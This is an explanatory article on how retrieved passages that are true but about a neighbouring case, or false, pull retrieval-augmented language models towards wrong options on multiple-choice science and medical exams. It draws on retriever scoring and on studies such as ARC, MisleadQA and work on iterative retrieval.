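# How retrieved passages that favour a wrong option mislead language models on hard multiple-choice questions

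## Multiple-choice questions, retrieval, and passages that support a wrong option

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts and adds the passages it finds to a language model's prompt. Developers use it to supply facts that a model did not learn in training, or that have changed since. Researchers often test it on multiple-choice exams in science and medicine, because each question has one agreed answer and a program can mark the responses.

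Retrieval sometimes lowers scores on these exams. A model that would have answered correctly without retrieval can switch to a wrong option after reading a passage that supports that option better than the right one. The passage may be accurate but concern a different disease, year or substance from the one in the question.

### The parts of a question

A multiple-choice item consists of a question and a list of options, usually four but as many as ten in some exams. The one option that examiners score as correct is the gold answer, and the others are distractors. A well-made distractor is close enough to the gold answer to tempt someone who knows the subject only roughly.

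*HYPER* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning better searches, includes a medical question that illustrates the problem: "Severe anaemia at birth is a feature of what?" The options are alpha-thalassaemia, beta-thalassaemia, hereditary persistence of fetal haemoglobin, and sickle cell disease. The gold answer is alpha-thalassaemia.

The thalassaemias are inherited disorders in which the body makes too little of one of the protein chains in haemoglobin. Adult haemoglobin contains alpha and beta chains, while fetal haemoglobin contains alpha but no beta chains. A fetus without working alpha genes is therefore severely anaemic in the womb. A fetus that cannot make beta chains is unaffected, and the disease appears some months after birth, once adult haemoglobin has largely replaced the fetal kind. Because both diseases can cause severe anaemia, only the words "at birth" separate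 the first option from the second.

### How a model's choice becomes a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If the prompt lists the options with letters and asks for a single letter, an evaluator can compare the probabilities of those letters and record the largest. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, a set of questions with deliberately misleading passages, write the rule as

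$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o \in O} p_m(o \mid q, O, C)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $O$ is the set of options, $C$ is the set of passages in the prompt, and $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ assigns to an option's letter. When $C$ is empty, the result is the model's closed-book answer, which uses only parametric knowledge (what the model learned in training).

The rule records which option scored highest but not by how much. In an invented example, a model gives alpha-thalassaemia, the correct answer, 0.46 and beta-thalassaemia 0.41. A passage that moves 0.03 from the first to the second leaves them at 0.43 and 0.44, so the recorded answer changes from right to wrong. This is called a harmful flip, and a change from wrong to right is called a helpful flip. The change in accuracy when retrieval is switched on equals the number of helpful flips minus the number of harmful ones, divided by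 the number of questions, so accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers flip in each direction.

Many evaluators let the model reason in writing before it answers. Chang and colleagues' prompt asks for step-by-step thinking followed by a letter in a fixed field, which a program then extracts. With this setup, a model can lose points for putting its answer in the wrong format. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks, gives no points on one science exam unless the answer has the form "Answer:" plus a letter, so a model with poor formatting can score below random guessing. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) also counts unreadable outputs as wrong. Some of an apparent loss from retrieval could therefore come from formatting errors, though in Chang and colleagues' test on a broad academic exam, unreadable answers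 never exceeded 1.2% for any model or method.

Most exams also force a choice. Chang and colleagues' prompt asks for a definite answer, so the model has no way to indicate that the passages are inadequate. Wang and colleagues add a fifth option, "Insufficient information", so that the model can abstain. They also rotate the gold answer and the tempting wrong option through positions A to D, because an option's position affects how models answer.

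### From query to answer

RAG runs a search before the model answers. The simplest form, single-query retrieval, uses the exam question as the only query. Chang and colleagues use this method as a baseline, and their medical version works as follows.

1. The collection is a set of medical textbooks, cut into short passages.
2. A retriever (here MedCPT, a model trained on records of real searches in the PubMed database) scores the passages against the question. The options play no part in the search.
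3. The fifteen passages with the highest scores go into the prompt, along with the question and its options.
4. The reader, which is the language model that does the answering, reasons over this material and gives a letter.

The reader for the anaemia question was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. In its written reasoning, the model cited a retrieved passage stating that the diagnosis of beta-thalassaemia major "is readily made during childhood on the basis of severe anemia", and then chose beta-thalassaemia.

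That passage appears to be accurate. It shares the question's main subject, severe anaemia, and firmly links it to one of the options. But many diseases cause severe anaemia, so such a passage settles the question only if it also shows that the symptoms can be present at birth, and this one is about childhood.

The deciding evidence was in the same textbooks. According to one passage, beta-chain disorders usually appear between 4 and 12 months of age. According to another, deletion of all four alpha-globin genes causes severe anaemia in the womb. Chang and colleagues then gave the same model several passages, including these two, retrieved with three more targeted queries. The model ruled out beta-thalassaemia because of the age of onset and chose the correct answer.

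When asked for a provisional answer before any search, the model had already proposed beta-thalassaemia, giving the mistaken reason that it causes severe anaemia from birth. The passage therefore supported an existing error rather than causing a harmful flip. The example is still a clear case of a true passage supporting a wrong option, and it arose naturally, from an ordinary search.

### Five kinds of passage

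Retrieved passages fall into five kinds according to how they affect the options, which is what matters for the score. The distinction between true text about another case and false text about the right case comes from Wang and colleagues. In the table, the clubfoot, definition and false-claim examples are illustrations, and the other two are passages from the textbooks.

| Kind of passage | Effect on the options | Example for the anaemia question |
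|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Bears on none of them | Bracing for clubfoot |
| On topic but neutral | Favours none of them | A definition of anaemia |
| True, but about another case | Supports a wrong option | Beta-thalassaemia major and severe anaemia in childhood |
| False | Supports a wrong option | A claim that beta-thalassaemia major causes severe anaemia at birth |
| Supports the gold answer | Favours the right option | Deletion of all four alpha-globin genes and severe anaemia in the womb |

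A misleading passage is one that supports a wrong option more strongly than the gold answer, whether or not its content is true. The option it supports is called the lure, which here is beta-thalassaemia. What follows is mainly about true passages that describe another case, because an ordinary search of a reliable collection can return them. False text that someone has planted in a collection is a different cause with a similar effect.

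Wang and colleagues make the distinction exact by treating a passage as a pair: a scope, meaning the entity, time and place it concerns, and a value asserted for that scope. Let $s$ be the scope in the question, $y^*$ the gold answer, $s'$ a neighbouring scope that differs in one respect, and $\ell$ the value that is correct there. Then

$$G = \langle s, y^* \rangle, \qquad S = \langle s', \ell \rangle, \qquad F = \langle s, \ell \rangle$$

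$G$ is the gold passage, $S$ is true but about another case, and $F$ is false. Suppose the question asks for the minimum wage in California on 1 January 2015. $S$ correctly gives the figure for 1 January 2016, and $F$ gives that same figure but changes the date to 2015. If the 2016 figure is among the options, both $S$ and $F$ support that wrong option.

A careful reader who has both $F$ and $G$ can notice that they contradict each other, but $S$ is consistent with $G$ because the two concern different dates. Checking passages for contradictions, or checking each against a reliable source, would therefore miss $S$. A reader can catch it only by checking whether it applies to the question asked.

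Whether a passage is misleading therefore depends on the question and the options. For a question about severe anaemia that appears during childhood, the beta-thalassaemia passage would be good evidence. If beta-thalassaemia were not among the options, the passage would have no wrong option to support. A passage can also favour the gold answer without mentioning it. The passage on the onset of beta-chain disorders helped the model in this way, by elimination. Wang and colleagues' constructed pairs contain a single claim with its scope spelled out, whereas a long passage from a real textbook may support an option in its first sentence and undercut it in the last.

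Studies do not always classify retrieved passages in the same way. Chang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 label each set of passages by its relation to the gold answer. "Entailed" means that the gold answer follows from the passages alone, and "useful but not entailed" means that they support it strongly but leave one step missing. Everything else is "not useful", including background material, mere keyword overlap, and passages that support another option more strongly. A count of "not useful" sets is therefore at best an upper limit on the number of misleading sets. Each label also applies to a whole set of up to fifteen passages, not to any single passage.

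### The exams and how the best models score on them

Most of the evidence comes from five exams. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of a 2018 collection of grade-school science questions, but part of its apparent difficulty came from how it was scored. Early evaluators often gave the model the question with one option at a time and compared how probable it found each option's text, usually with a correction for length. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) compares this method with showing all the options together, which raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, from 64% to 93%.

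One of Borchmann's examples, a question about which item has the greatest mass, shows why. "Puppy" is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse, so nobody can judge it in isolation. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions and estimated that 31% of those in ARC-Challenge are hard to answer without the other options, compared with 21% in the easier part of the collection.

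Differences in format also distort comparisons over time. Meta's published scores rose from 57.4% for Llama 2 70B to 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a gain of about 35 points. Borchmann reran both models with the options shown together and got 79.6% and 91.3%, a gain of about 12. Developers rarely publish the format, so Borchmann inferred it from which one reproduced the published figure. An exam's difficulty depends partly on its format, so accuracy figures from different papers are comparable only if the format matches.

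GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and most researchers use its 198-question Diamond subset. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports scores of 65% for experts with doctorates, 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, and 96.3% for the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), from another testing company, Vals AI, reports a top score of 95.45% and marks the exam as saturated, meaning the best models now score too close together for it to rank them.

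MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) with 92.38%, and Vals AI has retired this exam too. The current Intelligence Index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine tests and includes neither GPQA Diamond nor MMLU-Pro.

MedQA draws on the United States medical licensing exam. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) ranks OpenAI's o1 first at 96.52%, with almost all recent models above 95%. Vals AI sampled 2,000 questions, while most research on retrieval uses a fixed test set of 1,273, so small differences between scores on the two sets mean little. MMLU-Med consists of 1,089 medical questions from MMLU, the older exam on which MMLU-Pro builds. Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open-weight model, scored highest on MMLU-Med among the four models in Chang and colleagues'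 main experiments, at 90.2% closed-book and 90.6% with their search method.

If a model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly without passages, a passage could help on only the other four but could do harm on any of the 96. The models in most retrieval experiments are smaller and have more to gain. Chang and colleagues' four main reader models, for example, scored between 58.0% and 84.1% on MedQA without passages.

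## Why a search returns passages that support a wrong option

A retriever ranks passages by how closely they resemble the query. It does not check whether a passage applies to the exact case in the question. A good distractor is usually the right answer to a similar case, so accurate text about it tends to resemble the question too. The textbook sentence on beta-thalassaemia is a typical example. It matches "severe anaemia" exactly, and the only detail it doesn't match is "at birth".

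### How a retriever scores a passage

Older retrievers match words. Each word has a weight, which is higher the fewer passages contain it, and a passage's score is the sum of the weights of the query words that appear in it:

$$\text{score}(Q, P) = \sum_{t \in Q \cap P} w(t), \qquad w(t) = \log \frac{N}{n_t}$$

Here $Q$ is the query, $P$ is the passage, $N$ is the number of passages in the collection, and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$. BM25, the standard formula of this type, also adds less to the score each time a word is repeated and lowers the scores of long passages.

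*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced ARC, gives a question that shows the problem: "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The correct answer is luster, and the wrong options are mass, weight and hardness. Suppose a collection contains the two sentences in the table below. The sentences and weights are invented for illustration, but both sentences are true.

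| Query word | Weight | "The hardness of a mineral is a property determined by scratching it" | "Luster is the way light reflects from the surface of a mineral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mineral | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| determined | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| looking | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| property | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **4** |

The sentence about hardness scores 7, and the sentence about luster scores 4. The hardness sentence shares more of the question's wording because hardness, like luster, is a property that people determine. The word "looking" decides the answer but adds nothing to either total, because the luster sentence expresses that idea as "light reflects".

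Embedding retrievers are meant to fix that last problem. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and its training pushes texts with related meanings to point in similar directions. The score is often the cosine of the angle between the query's vector $\mathbf{u}$ and the passage's vector $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

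Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers without readable labels. This simplified example uses three, standing for minerals, testing a property, and appearance. The question is (3, 2, 1), the hardness sentence is (3, 3, 0), and the luster sentence is (2, 0, 3). The hardness sentence scores 0.94 and the luster sentence 0.67. The luster sentence has a high number for appearance, but appearance is a small part of the question's vector, and the hardness sentence matches the rest of it better.

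Exam writers unintentionally make a search more likely to return passages that support a wrong option. They choose wrong options of the same kind as the correct answer, such as another inherited blood disease or another property of minerals, and textbooks describe things of the same kind in the same vocabulary.

### Questions that defeated a search

ARC-Challenge consists of questions on which this kind of search failed. Clark and colleagues collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests and ran two simple programs on them. One of them, a search-based solver, worked in four steps.

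1. For each option, it sent the question plus that option to a search engine as a separate query. The engine covered a collection of web text of about 50 billion tokens (words and word fragments).
2. It took the highest-scoring sentence that shared at least one content word with the question and at least one with the option.
3. It gave that sentence's score to the option.
4. It chose the option with the highest score.

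The other solver ignored sentences and counted how often words occur near each other. It used pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x, y)$ is the probability that the phrases $x$ and $y$ appear within ten words of each other. The value is high when they appear together more often than chance predicts. The solver averaged this over all pairs of phrases from the question and the option, then picked the option with the highest average.

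If either solver was right, the question went into the Easy Set. A question about what a barometer measures went there because the web text contains many sentences such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer." The 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong became the Challenge Set. The mineral question is one of them because the web text has no sentence close to the right answer, and "mineral" occurs unusually often near "hardness" and "mass".

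For nearly every Challenge question, the search solver scored the best-matching sentence for some distractor above the best-matching sentence for the gold answer. The exceptions are questions where the gold answer tied for the top score. Clark and colleagues gave partial credit for these ties and kept the questions in the Challenge Set, which is why the solver scored 1.02% on the Challenge test questions instead of zero. A two-way tie earns half a point and a four-way tie a quarter, so ties account for roughly 2% to 4% of the test questions.

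However, a high-scoring sentence does not necessarily support its option. It may only mention minerals and hardness together. Some of the failures may also come from the scoring method. *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge* (Musa, Wang and colleagues, 2018) cites guidance against comparing relevance scores from different queries in Elasticsearch, the search engine that Clark and colleagues used. Their solver ran one query per option and compared the scores, so an option could score highest just because it had more words or rarer ones.

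Clark and colleagues selected these questions because the solver got them wrong, so its near-zero score does not estimate how often searches go wrong in general. The solver scored 74.48% on the Easy test questions. Weighting the Easy and selected questions by number gives about 50% for the whole test set, so the best match belonged to a wrong option on about half of these school questions.

The failure also depends on the collection and the search engine. Clark and colleagues reran the solver on the ARC Corpus of 14 million science-related sentences instead, and its Challenge score rose to 20.26%. Guessing gives 25.02%, with a margin of about 2.5 points. The pull towards distractors therefore persisted, but only weakly, and Clark and colleagues suggest that both collections contained sentences favouring the same distractors. An embedding retriever could fail on entirely different questions.

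Clark and colleagues estimated from an informal sample that the second collection mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions, though that knowledge is usually spread over several sentences. Each of those sentences only partly matches the question, so a search that ranks sentences by similarity to the question places them low on the list.

*A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this lowers accuracy. Annotators wrote their own queries to the same collection and marked the sentences that helped. For a question about metals, one annotator searched for the statement "metals are solid at room temperatures". An existing reading program answered 27 of 47 questions correctly from the sentences the annotators selected, but only 7 from the sentences returned when the query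 was the question plus its options. Guessing would get about 12 right, though with so few questions the shortfall could be luck. The 27 is best treated as an upper limit, because the annotators could check which option was correct while they searched.

GPQA (graduate-level, "Google-proof" questions and answers) tested whether its questions were Google-proof by giving them to people instead of programs. Skilled people from other fields, who could use the web, scored 34%, only nine points above guessing. Web access did not help them much, but the score cannot show why. They may have found convincing pages about a wrong option, found nothing useful, or found the right page and not understood it. GPQA is therefore weaker evidence than ARC-Challenge on what searches return, even though its questions are much harder.

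### How often retrieved text leans towards the gold answer

Both exams were built by deliberately seeking out hard questions. On ordinary exam questions, retrieved text favours the correct answer more often than chance would predict. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured this with questions from two university courses and from SciQ, a public set of science questions. They joined each question's options into one query, without the question itself, and used an embedding retriever to fetch the five closest passages from Wikipedia. They then assigned each passage to the option with the most similar vector and identified the option with the most passages. In a second version, they added the question to the query.

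The table gives the share of items on which the correct option had more passages than any distractor.

| Question set | Items | Guessing | Query: options only | Query: question and options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology, three options | 319 | 33.3% | 34.2% | 53.6% |
| Biopsychology, four options | 278 | 25.0% | 30.9% | 48.2% |
| Immunopharmacology | 489 | 25.0% | 27.4% | 38.2% |
| SciQ | 939 | 25.0% | 34.0% | 68.7% |

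Always picking the option with the most passages would beat guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 points when the search query leaves out the question, and by 13 to 44 points when the query includes it.

In the same results, even with the question included, one or more distractors drew at least as many passages as the correct option on 31% of SciQ items and 62% of immunopharmacology items. The SciQ figure is probably low because crowdworkers wrote those questions from passages in front of them, which ties the correct answer closely to existing text. The immunopharmacology items come from a specialised course and are closer to the exams that matter here.

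The advantage also depends on the collection and on who wrote the distractors. It was not consistent in BEIR, a broader mix of news, forum posts and other text. When Zotos and colleagues had language models write new distractors, the options-only advantage mostly vanished for two of the models and often grew for the other three. These counts measure closeness in topic rather than evidence, because a passage close to an option's vector may mention the option without supporting it.

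Live web searches show a similar pattern for general-knowledge questions. Hsia, Lipton and Singh (2026), in *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA*, studied questions in which one detail, such as a date or a version, separates the right answer from a near miss. They fetched the top 20 results for each question from a commercial search engine. For a question about the original Broadway production of *Wicked*, the retrieved pages mention Ariana Grande, who is in the film, more often than Kristin Chenoweth, who was in the stage cast. A near miss appeared in more of the results than the right answer did for 37% of questions in one set (294 of 796) and 35% in another (238 of 674).

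These passages came from ordinary web searches, but Hsia and colleagues kept only questions for which both the right answer and a near miss appeared in at least a tenth of the results. They warn against reading the shares as real-world frequencies. The counts do show that an ordinary search can return more pages for the neighbouring case than for the one in the question.

### Retrievers that already encode an answer

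Embedding retrievers have another weakness that word matching lacks. Developers build them from language models that already contain knowledge, and *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) shows that this knowledge affects the ranking. Passages score higher when they contain the answer the model already rates as likely.

Their main tests use constructed sentences. One query asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy. The expected answer is India, and the alternative, drawn from other answers to the same type of question, is Bulgaria. Avigad and colleagues first measured how much more probable the retriever's language model found the expected answer:

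$$x = \log p(\text{India}) - \log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

They kept only cases in which $x$ was positive, sampled 1,000 of them for each of eight retrievers, and ran two comparisons.

One comparison paired "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" with the same sentence about Bulgaria. A retriever that scored only the subject and the relation would rank each sentence first half the time. Sentences like the one about India ranked first in 62.5% of cases for DPR, an early embedding retriever, and in 94.6% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent and much larger one. The score gap widened as $x$ grew, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52.

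This result is partly excusable, because the expected answer is normally the true one and users want true passages ranked first. That excuse doesn't apply to the other comparison, which paired sentences such as "Mukul Roy died in India", which does not answer the question, and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", which addresses it. A retriever that follows the question should never rank the first kind of sentence higher, but DPR did so in 36.6% of cases and Qwen3-Embedding-8B in 65.0%. The rate for Qwen3-Embedding-8B was 75.0% in the half of the cases where its language model was most confident in the expected answer.

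On an exam, this bias should help when the answer the retriever encodes is correct. When that answer is a distractor, perhaps a more common disease with similar symptoms, the bias should pull up passages that mention it, including ones about a different relation or case. This is an inference, because Avigad and colleagues did not use multiple-choice questions. They did find the same tendency with natural passages. For questions with several correct answers, all eight retrievers ranked evidence for the answer they encoded above evidence for the others. The rates also come only from cases where the language model already leaned towards the expected answer, and they vary widely with the type of fact. Still, a larger retriever clearly does not fix the problem, which fits separate evidence that stronger retrievers return more distracting passages.

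### What to put in the query

A system can search with the question alone, with the question and all its options, or with the question and one option at a time. The mineral example shows how this choice changes the ranking. The option words now also have invented weights of 6 for luster, 5 for hardness, and 3 each for mass and weight, and the collection has a third true sentence.

| Sentence | Question alone | Question and all options | Question and one option (best score) |
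|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness, determined by scratching | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Luster, the way light reflects | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| "A mineral's hardness does not depend on its mass or weight" | 4 | 15 | 9 |

When the search query is the question alone, a passage doesn't score higher for mentioning an option. The search therefore favours none of the options, but it may return nothing about the correct answer. Boratko and colleagues used this query by default in their annotation tool and found that the results were often irrelevant.

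Adding all the options to the query retrieves text about them, but it also ranks passages higher if they name several options at once. In the table, the top sentence then names all three distractors and contains nothing about appearance. The result of 7 correct answers out of 47 came from this type of query.

Searching separately for each option means looking for evidence on the gold answer, but it also retrieves the best available sentence for every distractor. Accuracy then depends heavily on which results the reader model sees. Musa and colleagues tested two ways of selecting results on the ARC-Challenge test questions, using the same collection and the same reader. When they pooled all the results and kept the eight with the highest scores, accuracy was 25.12%, about the level of guessing. When they kept the top two for each option, typically also eight in total, accuracy was 31.61%.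 Under pooling, a distractor with several strong matches can take most of the eight places and leave none for the gold answer.

The experiments used different readers and questions, so their results can't be used to rank the three kinds of query. For instance, Musa and colleagues mention another system that reached 37.4% with a single joint query, but it used a different reader and gave it the top fifty results. More elaborate methods try to target the detail that separates one option from another, which none of these three kinds of query does.

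### Repeated searches that settle on the wrong substance

Many newer systems search several times, basing each query on what they have found so far. This can correct a bad first search or make its effects worse. If the first results are about a related substance rather than the one in the question, the next query may name that related substance and retrieve more text about it.

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in chemistry. The study tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,186 questions that need between one and four linked facts, or "hops". The questions require short written answers rather than a choice of options, so the results apply to multiple-choice exams only by analogy. A model could search up to five times. For each search, an embedding retriever specialised in chemistry returned ten passages. The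 model then wrote a partial answer and either searched again or finished.

Astaraki and colleagues use the term "distractor latch" for a run in which the retrieved text centres on a chemically similar but wrong family of compounds, such as benzylic compounds when the question requires phenoxyl ones. (Here "distractor" means misleading subject matter, not an answer option.) They identified latches by comparing the dominant family in the retrieved text with the entities on the known path to the answer. On questions that the model had answered wrongly closed-book, accuracy was 84.8% in runs without a latch and 30.9% in runs with one. The share of questions affected by latches ranged from 11.1% for GPT-5 to 24.2% for Mistral Large.

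Latches probably account for only part of the 53.9-point gap. A question about an obscure compound with well-known relatives is more likely to produce a latch and is also harder for other reasons, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. In 87.3% of all wrong answers, the right entity or claim had appeared somewhere in the retrieved text, but the model named another one, answered vaguely or merged several, so missing evidence does not fully explain the errors.

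Because the latch figures leave out questions that a model could already answer, they contain no harmful flips. Astaraki and colleagues count those separately, under the name "parametric memory suppression". The rate is

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{\text{right closed-book and wrong after retrieval}}{\text{right closed-book}}$$

The rate averaged 6.7% across the models, from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. Astaraki and colleagues suggest that the models with high rates abandoned correct knowledge in favour of misleading text. Other causes are possible. The system required the final answer to come strictly from the retrieved passages, so a model that knew the answer but had not found it there was not supposed to give it. The rate also counts every kind of wrong answer, not only those that the passages favoured.

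Repeated search still raised average accuracy here from 37.2% closed-book to 80.9%, which is higher than the 69.1% the models reached when they received all the necessary passages at once. The models had few correct answers to lose, because they started with so few. If a model that starts at 96% also had 6.7% of its correct answers turn wrong, it would lose 6.4 points, more than the 4 points it could gain if retrieval corrected all its errors.

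## How a passage changes the model's choice

A passage changes a model's answer by moving probability from one option to another. The more strongly the model preferred the gold answer beforehand, the more probability the passage must move, so the same passage can change the answer to one question but not another.

### The margin and the shift

Before it answers, a language model gives each option's letter a score called a logit, written $z$ below. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. For the gold answer $g$ and the lure $\ell$, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities (the log-odds) is therefore just the difference between their logits:

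$$m = \log \frac{p(g)}{p(\ell)} = z_g - z_\ell$$

The other options cancel out. When the prompt contains no passage, $m$ is the model's closed-book margin. Suppose a passage then changes the two logits by $\delta_g$ and $\delta_\ell$. The lure overtakes the gold answer if

$$\delta_\ell - \delta_g > m$$

The left-hand side measures how far the passage shifts the model towards the lure. The passage can do this by raising the lure's logit, lowering the gold answer's, or both. The lure becomes the recorded answer only if its logit also exceeds those of the remaining options.

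The table applies a shift of 1.5 to two questions. All the numbers are illustrative, and the other options keep their combined share.

| | Gold, closed-book | Lure, closed-book | Margin | Gold, with passage | Lure, with passage | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.70 | Lure |
| Wide margin | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.76 | 0.19 | Gold |

A shift of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the lure over the gold answer by about 4.5. A shift of 0.12 would have been enough to flip the question with the narrow margin. To flip the other question, a passage would have to multiply those odds by 18.

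An accuracy score does not measure these margins. The same passages can mislead two models with the same closed-book score on very different numbers of questions if many of one model's answers were close to guesses. The lure rate is the share of a model's correct closed-book answers that change to the lure after it reads the passage. A high rate can therefore mean that the passages are persuasive or that the model was unsure of its original answers.

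Bayes' rule also gives the size the shift should have. It is the logarithm of the probability that the passage would exist if the lure were correct, divided by the probability that it would exist if the gold answer were correct. A textbook would contain the same sentence about beta-thalassaemia in childhood whichever disease causes severe anaemia at birth, so that sentence should produce a shift of about zero.

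Real models shift even when the added text has nothing to do with the question. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice items with nine options. They placed a sentence about a slot machine before each question, and the sentence contained a number that was also one of the wrong options. In the control prompt, a string of Xs replaced the number. The average shift towards the option with that number ranged from 0.12 to 7.10 across four models and two kinds of number (too low and too high). Mentioning an option's content was therefore enough to change the odds.

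However, answers do not change in proportion to the size of the shift. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the shifts were about three times as large as in the base version, but the model's average estimate moved only about 25% to 50% further. Wider margins in the tuned model would explain this.

### True and false passages on the same questions

Wang and colleagues built MisleadQA to compare the effects of true and false passages while keeping the question, the options and the lure the same. It has 959 questions, none of them about science or medicine. 400 are about the minimum wage in a US state on a given date. Another 367 are about facts that vary with time or place, such as who was prime minister of India on a certain day. The remaining 192 are about different things with the same name, such as two Ohio townships called Adams.

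Each question comes with a gold passage, a true but out-of-scope passage (one about a neighbouring case) and a false passage. For Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, the gold answer is $4.25 and the lure is $5.15, the rate a year later. The other two options, $5.85 and $13.50, come from other years and appear in none of the passages.

Wang and colleagues made each false passage by replacing only the answer in the gold passage. They checked that the out-of-scope passage shared no more words with the question than the other two passages did, so closer wording cannot explain its effect. Pairs of annotators reviewed a sample of 150 questions, and both annotators approved 149.

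Six open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, answered every question under eight conditions. They answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, and the prompt did not tell them how to use the passages. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly closed-book, between 388 and 512 per model. The rows with two passages also exclude the few questions that a model got wrong with the gold passage alone.

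| Passages, in order | Gold answer | Lure | Abstention | Another wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| False only | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Gold, then out-of-scope | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Out-of-scope, then gold | 98.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gold, then false | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| False, then gold | 58.9% | 38.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

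On its own, the true but out-of-scope passage made the models lose 43% of their correct answers. More than a quarter of those losses were abstentions. Most exams do not allow abstaining, so the models would have had to pick an answer, possibly the lure. Other wrong options gained very little, so the passages drew the models to a particular answer and did not simply confuse them.

OLMo-2-13B chose the lure in 72.8% of cases, which raised the average across all six models to 29.3%. The other five ranged from 16.4% to 26.1%, and their average of 20.6% is a better guide to a typical model of this kind.

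The rate also varied with the type of question. It was 7.6% for facts that depend on place, between 28% and 36% for the two sets of wage questions and for other facts that change over time, and 73.6% for things that share a name. All the shared-name questions came from one source, so their wording may matter as much as the type of confusion. Some movement towards the lure is reasonable on the wage questions. States often keep the same wage rate for several years, so the 1998 figure could be a useful clue when a model is uncertain about the 1997 figure.

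Adding the gold passage almost eliminated the effect of the out-of-scope one. Averaged over both orders, the lure rate fell to 0.9%, compared with 21.0% for false passages, which contradict the gold passage.

This suggests that true passages about another case mislead the model mainly when retrieval has missed the deciding evidence. Having that evidence probably protects the model less on real exams, because MisleadQA's gold passages state the answer for exactly the case in the question and textbooks often don't. For the anaemia question, the model had to combine several passages to rule out beta-thalassaemia.

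With false passages, order made a large difference. Models chose the lure in 3.9% of cases when the gold passage came first and in 38.1% when the false passage did. All six models showed this pattern. The prompt put the passages after the question and options, so the first passage was also the nearest to the question, and the test cannot show whether the effect came from being first or being nearest. Either way, a system that uses this layout and lists passages by rank would give a false passage more influence by ranking it first.

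### Recognising that a passage does not apply

Models may choose the lure because they do not notice that the passage is about another case. Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 of the questions. They asked each model in a separate request whether a passage applied to the case in the question, regardless of whether the passage was true. The model could answer "applicable", "not applicable" or "cannot determine".

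The models correctly accepted all the gold passages and 96% of the false ones, but rejected only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages. This result is poor, because these passages are short and state their date, place or subject explicitly. Textbook passages often leave such details to a heading or an earlier paragraph, which may not be included in the model's input.

Recognising that a passage was out of scope helped the models but did not fully protect them. Among questions they had answered correctly closed-book, they chose the lure in 66.1% of cases where they had judged the out-of-scope passage applicable and in 20.3% of cases where they had correctly rejected it. OLMo-2-13B again inflates the second figure, as it chose the lure for 38 of the 61 passages it had rejected. Without it, the rate is about 12%.

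Models that recognised out-of-scope passages well did not always resist the lure well either. Gemma-3-12B rejected 97% of these passages and Llama-3.1-8B only about a third. On the questions in this sample that each model had answered correctly closed-book, Gemma still chose the lure in 14% of cases, compared with 22% for Llama.

The models judged the passages and answered the questions in separate requests, so a model that rejected a passage when asked about it may never have considered the passage's scope while answering. If so, the errors arise partly because the model doesn't make this check unprompted, although it can. Another explanation, based on the log-odds account, is that a model could notice the mismatch and still be swayed slightly by the mention of the lure, which would be enough to change its answer when the margin is narrow.

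### Correct answers that were guesses

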